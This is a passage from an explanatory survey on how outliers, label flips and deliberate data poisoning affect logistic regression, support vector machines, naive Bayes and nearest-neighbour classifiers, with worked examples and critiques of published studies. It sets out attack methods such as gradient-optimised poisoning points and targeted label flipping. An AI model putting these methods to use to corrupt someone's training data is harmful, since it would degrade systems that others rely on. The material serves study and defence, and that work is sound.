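In either case the model has a higher loss than the zero model, so the fitted slope vector cannot have length greater than δ. The same argument works for a smaller δ if the pairs are placed farther out.

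Adding points cannot make the slopes grow without limit, because the classes still overlap. Any boundary leaves at least one genuine point on the wrong side, and that point's loss grows as the slopes get steeper. But Croux and colleagues note that replacing enough of the overlapping observations can separate the classes, which makes the slopes diverge. In the ten-point example, restoring the flipped point's label is enough to separate the classes.

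Croux and colleagues tested the theorem on 39 measurements of whether blood vessels in the skin narrowed after a person breathed in. The two features were the volume of air and the rate of breathing, on a logarithmic scale, and the slopes fitted to the clean data were 5.22 and 4.63. They added one point labeled "narrowed" and moved it along a diagonal line. The point did not change the slopes when it was far out on the side where that label was correct. As it moved far out on the other side, both slopes approached zero and the share of correct classifications fell close to 50%, even though the theorem allows for four added points.

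They also simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations with two features, and added 11 bad leverage points to each. The average slopes fell from about 0.14 to between 0.02 and 0.03, but the share of the original observations that the model classified correctly fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%. The boundary stays in place when the slopes and the constant all shrink by the same factor, so the slopes can change a lot with little loss of accuracy.

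A nearly flat model can also do worse than guessing. In the ten-point example, an outlier at 39 makes the two class means equal, so the logistic slope is exactly zero. Moving the outlier farther out makes the slope slightly negative, so higher values count as evidence for A. The slope still approaches zero, as the theorem requires, but its negative sign puts the classes on the wrong sides of the boundary. With the outlier at 1,000, the slope is only −0.004 and the boundary lies near 4.5, but the model classifies just one of the ten clean points correctly.

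Shrinking slopes also make it harder to select the right features with the lasso, a penalty that sets small weights to zero. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* describes a test with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones. As the number of outliers rose from 0 to 5 and then 10, the relevant feature's weight fell into the range of the irrelevant features' weights.

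### Distant outliers in many dimensions

With one feature, an outlier can lie only to the left or to the right, and the far outlier pulls directly against class B. An outlier in data with thousands of features can lie in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) analyzes how a support vector machine that allows no margin violations behaves as the number of features grows and the number of training points stays fixed.

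The result reverses the lesson of the ten-point example, since very distant outliers become harmless. The machine can satisfy an outlier in a direction of its own by putting a little weight on that direction, and the farther away the outlier is, the less weight it needs. Nearby outliers do more damage. Let Δ be the squared distance between the two class means, and suppose that *r* outliers carry the label of one class, each at the same squared distance *D* from the midpoint between the means (with the outlier's own random variation included in *D*). When

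$$
r>\frac{4D}{\Delta},
$$

every genuine point in that class stops being a support vector, and the outliers alone represent the class. If *D* equals Δ, this takes five outliers. A group of *r* equidistant outliers acts like one outlier at a squared distance of *D*/*r*.

If both classes contain outliers, their effects on the constant *b* oppose each other. Nakayama shows that at most one class can then collapse, and that equal contamination leaves the boundary unchanged in the limit even though the margin shrinks. These results assume that the outliers' directions are unrelated to one another and to the difference between the classes. This assumption is plausible for faulty measurements in high-dimensional data such as gene readings, but an attacker would have good reason to violate it by placing points along the line between the class means.

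### A single computed point in 2012

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how much one deliberately placed training point could affect a support vector machine. Earlier poisoning studies of this kind had dealt only with simple anomaly detectors. The 2012 attack starts with a copy of a genuine training point, flips its label, and then changes its features in many small steps. After each step, it retrains the machine and calculates which change would most increase the hinge loss on a separate validation set. This calculation is possible because a small movement of the poisoned point changes the solution smoothly, as long as the same points remain support vectors.

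"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (Biggio et al., 2012) tests its attack on linear support vector machines, with *C* = 1, trained to distinguish two handwritten digits: 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each machine had 100 training images, so adding one malicious point contaminated about 1% of the data. In the runs shown, that point raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack started from a point with a flipped label, which did much less harm on its own.

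The poisoned images gradually came to resemble the class whose label they carried. For instance, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1. In a separate test on artificial data with two features, the poisoned point moved outward until it reached the corner of the region the researchers allowed. They had to set a limit because a linear support vector machine's validation loss keeps growing as the point moves farther out.

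Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they called generally unrealistic, and could choose the label. They also used only 100 training images, so each point had an unusually large share of the weight. When they added more poisoned points and averaged over repeated runs, the error rose steadily with ε but varied a lot between runs. The result is good evidence that a linear support vector machine trained on little data can be fragile in the worst case, but weak evidence about the typical loss with a large dataset.

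Koh and Liang later used influence to attack a classifier by altering training images too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier was a logistic regression trained to tell dogs from fish, using features from a fixed neural network. They attacked each test image separately. Changing one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and changing ten reversed all but one. The alterations were large in the network's features, which the linear boundary used.

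### Label flips that change one answer

That attack was targeted, since each attempt aimed at a single prediction. Someone could also target a prediction by changing only training labels. The minimum number of label changes needed to reverse a linear classifier's answer on one input indicates how firmly the training data support that answer, even if the classifier's overall accuracy is high.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, estimated the smallest set of training labels that must be flipped to change a prediction, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They used influence to predict how much each label flip would change the probability for the chosen input, ranked the flips, and added up their effects until the total was enough to change the predicted class. When the method found a set of labels, it often contained less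 than 2% of the training data. After they flipped those labels and retrained the model, the prediction changed for between 39% and 87% of test inputs, depending on the dataset and features. The abstract's claim that flipping fewer than 2% of labels can "always" reverse a prediction is therefore too strong.

They also flipped a growing share of the training labels at random. The model's accuracy did not noticeably decline with up to 30% of the labels flipped, but the number of further flips needed to reverse an answer fell clearly over the same range. Measuring accuracy alone can therefore miss damage that makes individual answers easier to overturn.

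*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows that the victim will use a linear classifier but not how the victim will train it. It defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must be changed so that some linear classifier fits every label and puts the chosen input in the attacker's class. In the ten-point example, the attacker must flip the labels at 7 and 8 to get a new input at 8.5 into class A. An input at 6.5 requires no flips, because a boundary at 6.7 already fits all ten labels, although all three models above put the clean boundary at 6 and would classify the input as B.

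They prove that deciding whether this number lies below a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof converts vertex cover, a well-known hard problem, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Each node becomes a training point labelled −1 with a feature of its own. Each link becomes a point labelled +1 with the features of its two nodes and one extra feature shared by all links. The attacker wants an input with only the extra feature to be classified as −1, so that feature must have a negative weight. A link can then keep its label only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, which requires flipping that node's label. The smallest attack therefore flips the labels of the nodes in the smallest cover.

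The argument as printed works only if the constant *b* is zero. If every weight is 5 and *b* is −10, all the nodes, links and the attacker's input are classified as desired without any flips. The theorem still holds, because the proof can be repaired by adding enough points with all features at zero and the label +1 that a negative *b* would require too many flips. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* proves that the defender's problem of choosing which outliers to discard to get the widest margin is also NP-complete.

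Since the minimum number of label flips is hard to compute, Gupta and colleagues calculate bounds on it. For the lower bound, they divide the training data into small parts, find the minimum for each part and add these up. A set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum cannot exceed the true number. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, train a linear classifier and count the original training labels that it gets wrong. Flipping those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly.

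They tested 15 datasets. Four of them show how much the results vary:

| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Answer changed after retraining | Average flips, Yang and colleagues' method | Answer changed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% | 227 | 4% |
| Film reviews, word features | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% | 67 | 61% |
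| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% | 42 | 46% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% | 7,013 | 7% |

The bounds are far apart, so for most inputs they constrain the exact number only loosely. The upper bounds for film reviews and loans, at 25% and 32% of the training data, also overstate what an attacker would need, because the definition requires a perfect fit and every training point that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway counts as a flip. Yang and colleagues' method changed many of the same answers with far fewer flips, although its averages cover only the inputs for which it found a set of flips, which were 8% of the digits and 19% of the census inputs.

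For the digits, the error is in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which flipping two training labels allows a linear classifier to classify a 0 as a 4, but on average, flipping the labels they identified and retraining produced the attacker's intended prediction only 17% of the time. Some linear classifier fits the changed labels and makes that prediction, but ordinary training usually produces a different one.

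## Probability estimates in naive Bayes and logistic regression

Outliers that shrink the slopes of a logistic regression make its probabilities underconfident, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. Naive Bayes can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a wrong class a probability close to 100%.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the inputs to which it gives an 80% probability of B, about 80% should belong to B. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, define the expected calibration error as the average gap between the two. To estimate it, one sorts the test inputs into *M* bins by predicted probability and computes

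$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\big| ,
$$

where *n*ₘ is the number of inputs in bin *m*, ȳₘ is the share of them that belong to B, and p̄ₘ is their average predicted probability. Opposite errors within a bin can cancel, which makes the estimate too low. A low calibration error also doesn't make a model useful. With balanced classes, a model that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated.

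Log loss penalises both uncertain predictions and confident wrong ones. Assigning the correct class a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, while assigning it 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

### Three quantities that a bad point changes

Gaussian naive Bayes gives class *c* a probability proportional to

$$
s_c\prod_{j}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_{cj}^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_j-\mu_{cj})^2}{2\sigma_{cj}^2}\right),
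$$

where *s* is the class's share of the training points, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of feature *j* within that class. *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) describes fitting the means and standard deviations by maximum likelihood. For a bell curve, this gives the plain mean and variance of the class's training points. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) uses the same kind of product for features with a fixed list of values, and varies the class shares and the feature distributions separately to see when a prediction changes.

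Suppose a class has *k* points with variance σ², and someone adds a point at a distance *d* from their mean. The class share rises slightly, the mean moves by *d*/(*k* + 1), and the variance becomes

$$
\frac{k}{k+1}\,\sigma^2+\frac{k\,d^2}{(k+1)^2}.
$$

In Gaussian naive Bayes, doubling an outlier's distance from the class mean doubles the shift in the mean but quadruples the amount added to the variance, so a distant point mainly widens the fitted curve.

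### The ten-point example under naive Bayes

With one feature and two classes, the log-odds of A against B are

$$
\ln\frac{s_A}{s_B}+\frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2}-\frac{(x-\mu_A)^2}{2\sigma_A^2}+\frac{(x-\mu_B)^2}{2\sigma_B^2}.
$$

The model predicts A when this sum is positive.

| | Clean | With the far outlier | With the flipped point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
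| Mean and variance of A | 3 and 2 | 7.67 and 110.6 | 4 and 6.7 |
| Mean and variance of B | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2.5 |
| Inputs predicted as B | Above 6 | 6.3 to 11.8 | 7.03 to 17.0 |
| Clean points right | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Log loss on the clean points | 0.010 | 0.136 | 0.131 |

The far outlier changes the share term by only 0.18. It changes the variance term by 2.0, because A's curve becomes more than seven times as wide and correspondingly lower. Near 9, B's tall, narrow curve is much higher than A's. Farther out on both sides, B's curve falls so fast that A's is higher. The classifier therefore assigns only an interval around 9 to B, and it assigns everything beyond 11.8 to A.

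The contaminated model still classifies all ten clean points correctly, so the measured accuracy loss is zero, but its probabilities are much worse. It gives the point at 11 a 71% probability of B, down from above 99.999% in the clean model. It also gives A a probability of 58% for an input at 12 and 99.9% for an input at 15, although both belong to B under the true rule.

The measured error rate therefore depends on where the test inputs lie. The contaminated model misclassifies about 3% of inputs spread evenly between 1 and 11, but 25% of inputs spread evenly between 1 and 15. The wide gap between the classes in this example also limits the number of errors. If some genuine members of A lay between 6.3 and 11.8, the model would assign them all to B.

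The linear model with two bell curves and a shared variance classified five of the ten points correctly after the same outlier was added. With separate variances, the outlier mostly widens A's curve, which limits the damage near the genuine data. Moving the outlier to 1,000 widens B's interval only to 4.3–13.7 and misclassifies one more point, the one at 5. The interval widens roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the outlier's distance. Logistic regression with the outlier at 1,000 classified one of the ten points correctly.

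The flipped point lowers accuracy more here than the far outlier does. It moves the lower boundary just past 7, so the model classifies the clean point at 7 as A, with a probability of 0.51. The flipped point and the outlier have about the same effect on log loss.

An inflated variance also makes the outlier harder to detect. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) warns that a couple of extreme points can widen a class so much that no later input counts as an outlier. In the example, the point at 31 lies only 2.2 standard deviations from A's contaminated mean, inside the usual cutoff of about 2.6. Moving it farther out would not push it past the cutoff, because the standard deviation grows with the distance, and no point in a class of six can lie more than 2.24 standard deviations from the mean.

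### Class shares in the farthest-point study

Paracha and colleagues found that farthest-point flips severely damaged naive Bayes on Iris, and they looked for the cause in the model's class probabilities:

| Dataset and class | Clean | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, class 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Iris, class 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Iris, class 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ISIC, class 0 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
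| ISIC, class 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ISIC, class 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| ISIC, class 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

For the ten MNIST digits, no figure changed by more than 0.01. Paracha's thesis describes these numbers as the model's confidence in classifying an instance, but they are almost certainly the share of instances in each class. For example, the 0.76 for ISIC equals the share of benign lesions in the test set, 115 of 151.

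Paracha and colleagues attribute the failure on Iris to a change in the ranking of the classes, in which the most probable class becomes the least probable. The log-odds formula can be used to test this explanation. A class share enters the formula only through its logarithm, so going from clean data to 15% flipped labels changes the log-odds between any two Iris species by at most 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3. This can reverse the model's choice between two species only if the less probable one already had at least 43% of their combined probability. Few flowers are that close to a tie, yet the reported accuracy losses run from 37 to 56 percentage points.

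The pattern across the table doesn't fit the explanation either. On Iris, the shares moved more when 10% of labels were flipped (the largest change in log-odds was 0.51) than when 15% were, yet Paracha and colleagues describe the model as failing at 15%. They report less damage on ISIC, even though the log-odds between classes 2 and 0 changed by about 1.4, a figure made imprecise by rounding.

Changes in the means and variances probably caused most of the harm. In the standard Iris data, setosa petals have a mean length of 1.46 cm and a variance of 0.03, while virginica petals average 5.55 cm. If an attacker relabels seven virginica flowers as setosa and leaves the 50 original setosa flowers unchanged, the setosa mean rises to 1.96 cm and the variance to 1.86, about 60 times the clean value. For a petal of 5.55 cm, the squared-distance term that counts against setosa then drops from about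 280 to 3.5. The change of 0.28 from the class shares is negligible by comparison. The study doesn't report the fitted means or variances needed to confirm this explanation.

### Random flips and the pull towards one half

Random flips have a simple effect on an ideal probability estimate, one that matches the training labels' true frequencies at every input. Let *p* be the true probability that an input belongs to B. A training point there carries the label B if it belongs to B and kept its label, or if it belongs to A and lost it. The share of B labels is therefore

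$$
\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon ,
$$

a formula that *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) credits to earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$
\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).
$$

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels at random moves every probability towards one half by the same proportion. If ε is 20%, for example, a true probability of 100% becomes 80%. As long as ε is below 50%, no probability crosses one half, so the predicted class stays the same.

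The same formula applies to class shares. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped labels at random in four two-class datasets, mostly of network traffic, and listed the class shares that naive Bayes learned. At 10% flips, one class's share fell from 0.64 to 0.61, and the shares in all four datasets match the formula to two decimal places. At 15%, the shares moved farther than the formula predicts, roughly as if more than 20% of the labels were wrong. The 15% flips may have been applied to labels that already contained the 10% flips, which would make 22% of the labels wrong.

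Paracha and colleagues call the effect on the class probabilities minimal, which is fair for the class shares but indicates little about the model's other parameters. Their tables of attack success give identical figures for naive Bayes and the support vector machine at every contamination rate on all four datasets. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the tables are not reliable evidence of how much the attack harmed naive Bayes.

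A flexible enough model can come close to the ideal estimate. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same shrinkage for a neural network trained to convergence. Logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes are more rigid. With 10% random flips in the ten-point example, the ideal estimate is 90% everywhere above 6 and 10% everywhere below. Neither model can produce such a step, because their curves keep rising towards 100%. Averaging over all possible random flips, and fitting logistic regression without a penalty, gives these probabilities of B:

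| Input | Ideal estimate | Logistic regression | Gaussian naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Both boundaries stay at 6 because the two classes mirror each other, so accuracy doesn't change. Most of the lost confidence is near the boundary, where a clinic or a spam filter would be most likely to use a probability threshold. In less symmetrical data, the boundary may also move if the model cannot match the ideal estimate.

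### One-sided and targeted flips

When errors affect one class more than the other, the formula needs two flip rates. Let α be the share of B points that receive the label A, and β the share of A points that receive the label B. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, give the resulting probability of B as

$$
\tilde p=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,p+\beta .
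$$

If 20% of B points are relabeled as A and no A points change, even an ideal estimate of the probability of B falls from *p* to 0.8*p*. An input with a true probability of 50% now gets 40%, and the boundary moves so that the model predicts B only where the true probability exceeds 62.5%. The accuracy loss depends on how many inputs have true probabilities between 50% and 62.5%. Where the classes are well separated, there may be hardly any such inputs, and nearly half of B could be flipped before the predictions changed.

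Poyiadzi and colleagues use this shift to detect one-sided errors. An expert picks out inputs that could equally well belong to either class, and a logistic regression trained on the suspect labels estimates their class probabilities. If the labels are clean or the flips are equally common in both classes, the estimates should centre on one half. With one-sided flips, they centre on (1 − α + β)/2. The researchers then use a standard significance test to check whether the estimates differ from one half by more than chance would produce. The method works only if the expert can find such inputs and logistic regression fits well enough that a difference is due to the labels rather than a poor fit.

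An attacker can make the flip rate depend on the features too. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the formula by letting α and β vary from one input to another:

$$
\tilde p(x)=(1-\alpha(x))\,p(x)+\beta(x)\,(1-p(x)).
$$

Farthest-point flips are an extreme case. Even if ε is only 20% overall, the flip rate is 100% in the regions the attacker chooses. In those regions, *p* becomes 1 − *p*, so an ideal estimate predicts the wrong class.

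In the ten-point example, farthest-point flips at a 20% rate relabel 1 as B and 11 as A. The class means in naive Bayes become 5 and 7, and both variances become 10. The boundary stays at 6 and all ten clean points are still classified correctly, but the probability of B at 11 falls to 73%, and the log loss on the clean points rises from 0.010 to 0.447. Logistic regression without a penalty gives almost the same probabilities. Flipping 2 and 10 as well, which brings the rate to 40%, moves A's mean above B's and reverses both models, so they misclassify all ten clean points. Checking log loss on trusted data would have revealed the problem at 20%, before accuracy fell.

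### Measured calibration error

In *LWCal*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how label errors affect the probabilities that random forests estimate. They used nine two-class datasets, six random seeds and forests of 160 trees, and tested on clean labels. In half of the runs, they flipped labels in both classes at the same rate, and in the other half they flipped positives more often than negatives. They then tried to correct the probabilities using a separate set of labelled data with the same kind of errors.

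One repair was isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted probability with a frequency observed in the extra data and never maps a higher prediction to a lower frequency. The paper's own method, LWCal, does the same but gives less weight to points with labels to which the forest assigns a low probability.

| Labels flipped | ECE, no repair | ECE, isotonic | ECE, LWCal | Log loss, no repair | Log loss, isotonic | Log loss, LWCal |
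|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.298 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.381 | 0.347 | 0.279 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 | 0.479 | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.700 |

As the flip rate rose from 30% to 40%, the unrepaired forests' calibration error fell while their log loss kept rising, so they would seem to have improved if judged by calibration error alone.

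An ideal estimate under equal flips would have a calibration error of at most 0.10 when 10% of the labels are wrong. The forests' error of 0.158 is larger, so some of it probably comes from the forests themselves. Averaging trees that disagree also pulls probabilities towards one half, even on clean data. These figures do not transfer directly to naive Bayes or logistic regression, whose errors depend on how well their curves fit the data.

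LWCal worked well with up to 30% of labels flipped, but at 40% its log loss was slightly worse than the 0.693 obtained by always predicting 50%. When the errors fell mainly on one class, it raised the average log loss from 0.428 to 0.450, whereas with equal flips it lowered the loss from 0.448 to 0.367. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse result to the biased class shares in the extra data. Isotonic regression with clean extra labels reached an average calibration error of 0.057, half of LWCal's 0.113.

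Clean labels are just as important for measuring calibration. If two classes are perfectly separated and 10% of both the training and the test labels are flipped at random, an ideal estimate gives the more likely class a probability of 90%. Since 90% of the test labels agree, the calibration error appears to be zero, but it is 0.10 when measured against the true labels. Hanada and Futami show that more test data generally do not remove this bias, and that a majority vote among several labellers may not remove it either.

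Their correction replaces each test label *y*, coded as 0 or 1, with

$$
u=\frac{y-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta},
$$

whose average at any predicted probability equals the true frequency. With 10% flips in both directions, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. A bin in which 90% of the labels are 1 then averages exactly 1, which reveals the hidden error of 0.10.

The flip rates α and β are usually unknown, but they can be estimated when several people label the same inputs and make their mistakes independently. The method also assumes that, within each class, errors are equally likely whatever probability the model predicts. Farthest-point flips violate that assumption because the attacker chooses the points the model is most confident about.

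## Distances and votes in nearest-neighbour classifiers

A bad training point can directly change a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction for an input only if it is among the *k* training points closest to that input, which vote on the prediction. The classifier has no weights, means or variances for the point to distort.

### One vote among *k*

In the ten-point example, every input between 1 and 11 lies within 10 units of all ten genuine points and at least 20 units from the far outlier. The outlier is therefore always the eleventh-nearest neighbour and votes on these inputs only when *k* is 11. With *k* = 1, the outlier causes inputs above 21 to be assigned to class A, but no test point lies there. The same outlier halved the accuracy of the support vector machine and logistic regression.

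The flipped point at 9 sits in the middle of class B, where it gets a vote on many inputs. With *k* = 1, it casts the only vote on inputs between 8.5 and 9.5, so the classifier misclassifies the clean point at 9. With *k* = 3, it votes on every input above 7, but two genuine members of B outvote it each time, so no prediction changes.

| *k* | Clean data | With the far outlier | With the flipped point |
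|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 or 10 |
| 7 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 or 10 |
| 9 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Raising *k* further makes the flipped label harmful again. With *k* = 5, inputs just above 6 already get two of their five votes from class A, across the gap, and the flipped point adds a third. The boundary moves from 6 to 7, and the prediction for the clean point at 7 depends on how the software breaks ties. With *k* = 9, the classifier uses all but one of the ten points. It predicts A everywhere, because the flip has left A with six members and B with four.

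Some versions weight each vote by the inverse of the neighbour's distance. With the flipped point in the training data, this weighting raises the score at *k* = 9 from five to nine, because distant members of A get little weight. At *k* = 3 it lowers the score from ten to nine, because for inputs close to 9 the flipped point outweighs its two neighbours combined. The classifier then predicts A between about 8.59 and 9.41, almost as wide an interval as with *k* = 1.

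### Harm through rescaling

An outlier that is too far away to vote can still harm the classifier by changing the distances between other points. If a user divides each feature by its range, an outlier that stretches one feature's range from 10 to 30 shrinks every other scaled difference in that feature to a third of what it would have been.

Suppose the points also have a second feature, which runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the class. A new input has the values 9 and 0.2. A training point from class B has the values 10 and 0.5, and one from class A has the values 5 and 0.2.

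| Rescaled distance from the new input | Clean data | With the far outlier |
|---|---|---|
| To the B point | √(0.10² + 0.30²) = 0.32 | √(0.03² + 0.30²) = 0.30 |
| To the A point | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The A point is now closer, although it differs from the input by four units in the only feature that separates the classes. The useless second feature determines which points are nearest. If it also separated the classes, the outlier would do much less harm.

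A larger dataset gives no protection here. The range depends only on the two most extreme values, so one bad value among a million points compresses the feature as much as one among ten. Dividing by the standard deviation is safer because the outlier's effect fades as the dataset grows. In the ten-point example, the outlier raises the standard deviation from 3.3 to 7.9, which shrinks distances by a factor of 2.4. Among 10,000 points, an outlier would have to lie about 100 standard deviations from the mean to double the variance, and even that would shrink distances by only 29%.

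### Independent random flips

Take an input in a region where all the genuine training points belong to one class, and flip each label there independently with probability ε. With *k* = 1 the prediction is wrong with probability ε. With *k* = 3 it is wrong if two or three of the neighbours have flipped labels:

$$
3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3=3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3 .
$$

For any odd *k*, the error is the probability that flipped labels form a majority:

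$$
e_k=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{k-j}.
$$

| Labels flipped | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 15% | 15% | 6.1% | 2.7% | 0.06% |
| 25% | 25% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

Using more neighbours reduces errors when ε is below 50% but increases them when ε is above 50%, because the majority is then usually wrong.

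*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) extends the sum to any number of classes. The correct label then wins if it gets more votes than any other single label, so accuracy depends on how the flipped labels are distributed. Suppose that in a ten-class problem someone replaces 60% of the labels with labels drawn at random from all ten. About 46% of the neighbours still carry the correct label and 6% carry each of the others, so a large *k* nearly always gives the right answer. If all the replaced labels in each class are instead changed to the same wrong label, that label gets 60% of the votes, and a large *k* nearly always gives the wrong answer. The paper's formula closely matched measured accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet.

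Where two classes overlap, as they often do in real data, randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the gap between their vote shares by 1 − 2ε. Near the boundary, the classifier then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many neighbours to be equally reliable, or roughly twice as many when ε is 15%. Adding training data can supply them. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels* that when both classes have the same flip rate, the method converges as fast as it does with clean labels. When the rates differ, it still classifies most inputs correctly, but the flips cause it to misclassify a few.

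Those few inputs have true probabilities between one half and the shifted boundary described for naive Bayes. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) analyses a correction that moves the voting threshold instead. The method estimates β, the rate at which A points became B, as the smallest share of B labels in any neighbourhood. It estimates α, the rate at which B points became A, as the smallest share of A labels. The classifier then predicts B when B's share of the votes reaches (1 − α + β)/2. In the earlier case of 20% one-sided flips from B to A, the threshold is 40%, so with *k* = 15 six votes for B are enough instead of eight. The estimates are good only if some neighbourhoods really contain a single class.

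### Farthest-point flips and the number of neighbours

Paracha and colleagues varied *k* in their study of farthest-point flips. The last column below gives the error that independent flips at the same rate would cause in a two-class region, with ties at *k* = 10 broken by a coin toss.

| Dataset and flips | *k* | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Loss, in points | Independent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
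| Iris, 15% | 3 | 94.73 | 81.57 | 13.2 | 6.1 |
| Iris, 15% | 5 | 97.50 | 92.10 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Iris, 15% | 10 | 97.36 | 94.73 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Iris, 15% | 15 | 97.36 | 92.10 | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 25% | 3 | 98.16 | 85.34 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| MNIST, 25% | 5 | 97.55 | 76.14 | 21.4 | 10.4 |
| MNIST, 25% | 10 | 96.94 | 83.68 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 25% | 15 | 96.55 | 87.52 | 9.0 | 1.7 |

The Iris losses amount to five flowers at *k* = 3 and one or two at the other settings, so they support only the general point that three neighbours are too few. At *k* = 5, which the surrogate model uses, the loss is about a quarter of the 22.81 points reported in the study's abstract. That figure seems to come from a different split.

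The MNIST test set is large enough that the differences are not just sampling noise. At *k* = 5 and above, the losses are two to five times what independent flips would cause. Having ten classes rather than two cannot explain the excess, because flipped labels that disagree with one another do less harm than the two-class formula assumes. The likelier explanation is that the flips were clustered, leaving some regions with far more than 25% of their labels wrong.

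Clustering can also explain why three neighbours do better than five, but not why the gap is so large. If a share δ of the labels in a region is wrong, going from three neighbours to five changes the error by 3(2δ − 1)δ²(1 − δ)². The error rises when δ is above one half, but never by more than 5.4 points, and the gap in the table is 9.2 points. The attack may have flipped different labels for different values of *k*, or the figure for *k* = 5 may come from an unusual run.

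On the ISIC skin lesion dataset, clean accuracy ranged from 70% to 82% depending on *k*. Even the highest accuracy was no more than six points above the score for always answering "benign", so the accuracy losses on this dataset provide little information about the votes.

### Why clustered flips do more harm

Independent flips do little damage because the wrong labels are spread thinly and are outvoted in most neighbourhoods. Drory and colleagues contrast them with an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. Almost every neighbourhood then lies entirely inside or outside the mislabelled region, so the error is close to ε whatever the value of *k*. With 20% of the labels wrong and *k* = 15, the error is about 20%, compared with 0.4% for independent flips.

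Farthest-point flips can create such regions because the farthest points often lie next to each other. In the ten-point example, the 40% attack that reversed naive Bayes and logistic regression flips the labels at 1, 2, 10 and 11. After these flips, the nearest-neighbour method classifies six of the ten clean points correctly with *k* = 1 or *k* = 3, all ten with *k* = 5, and none with *k* = 7. With five neighbours, the three correct labels in each class outvote the two flipped ones. With seven, the two extra neighbours are correctly labelled points of the opposite class, and their votes and the two flipped labels form a majority of four.

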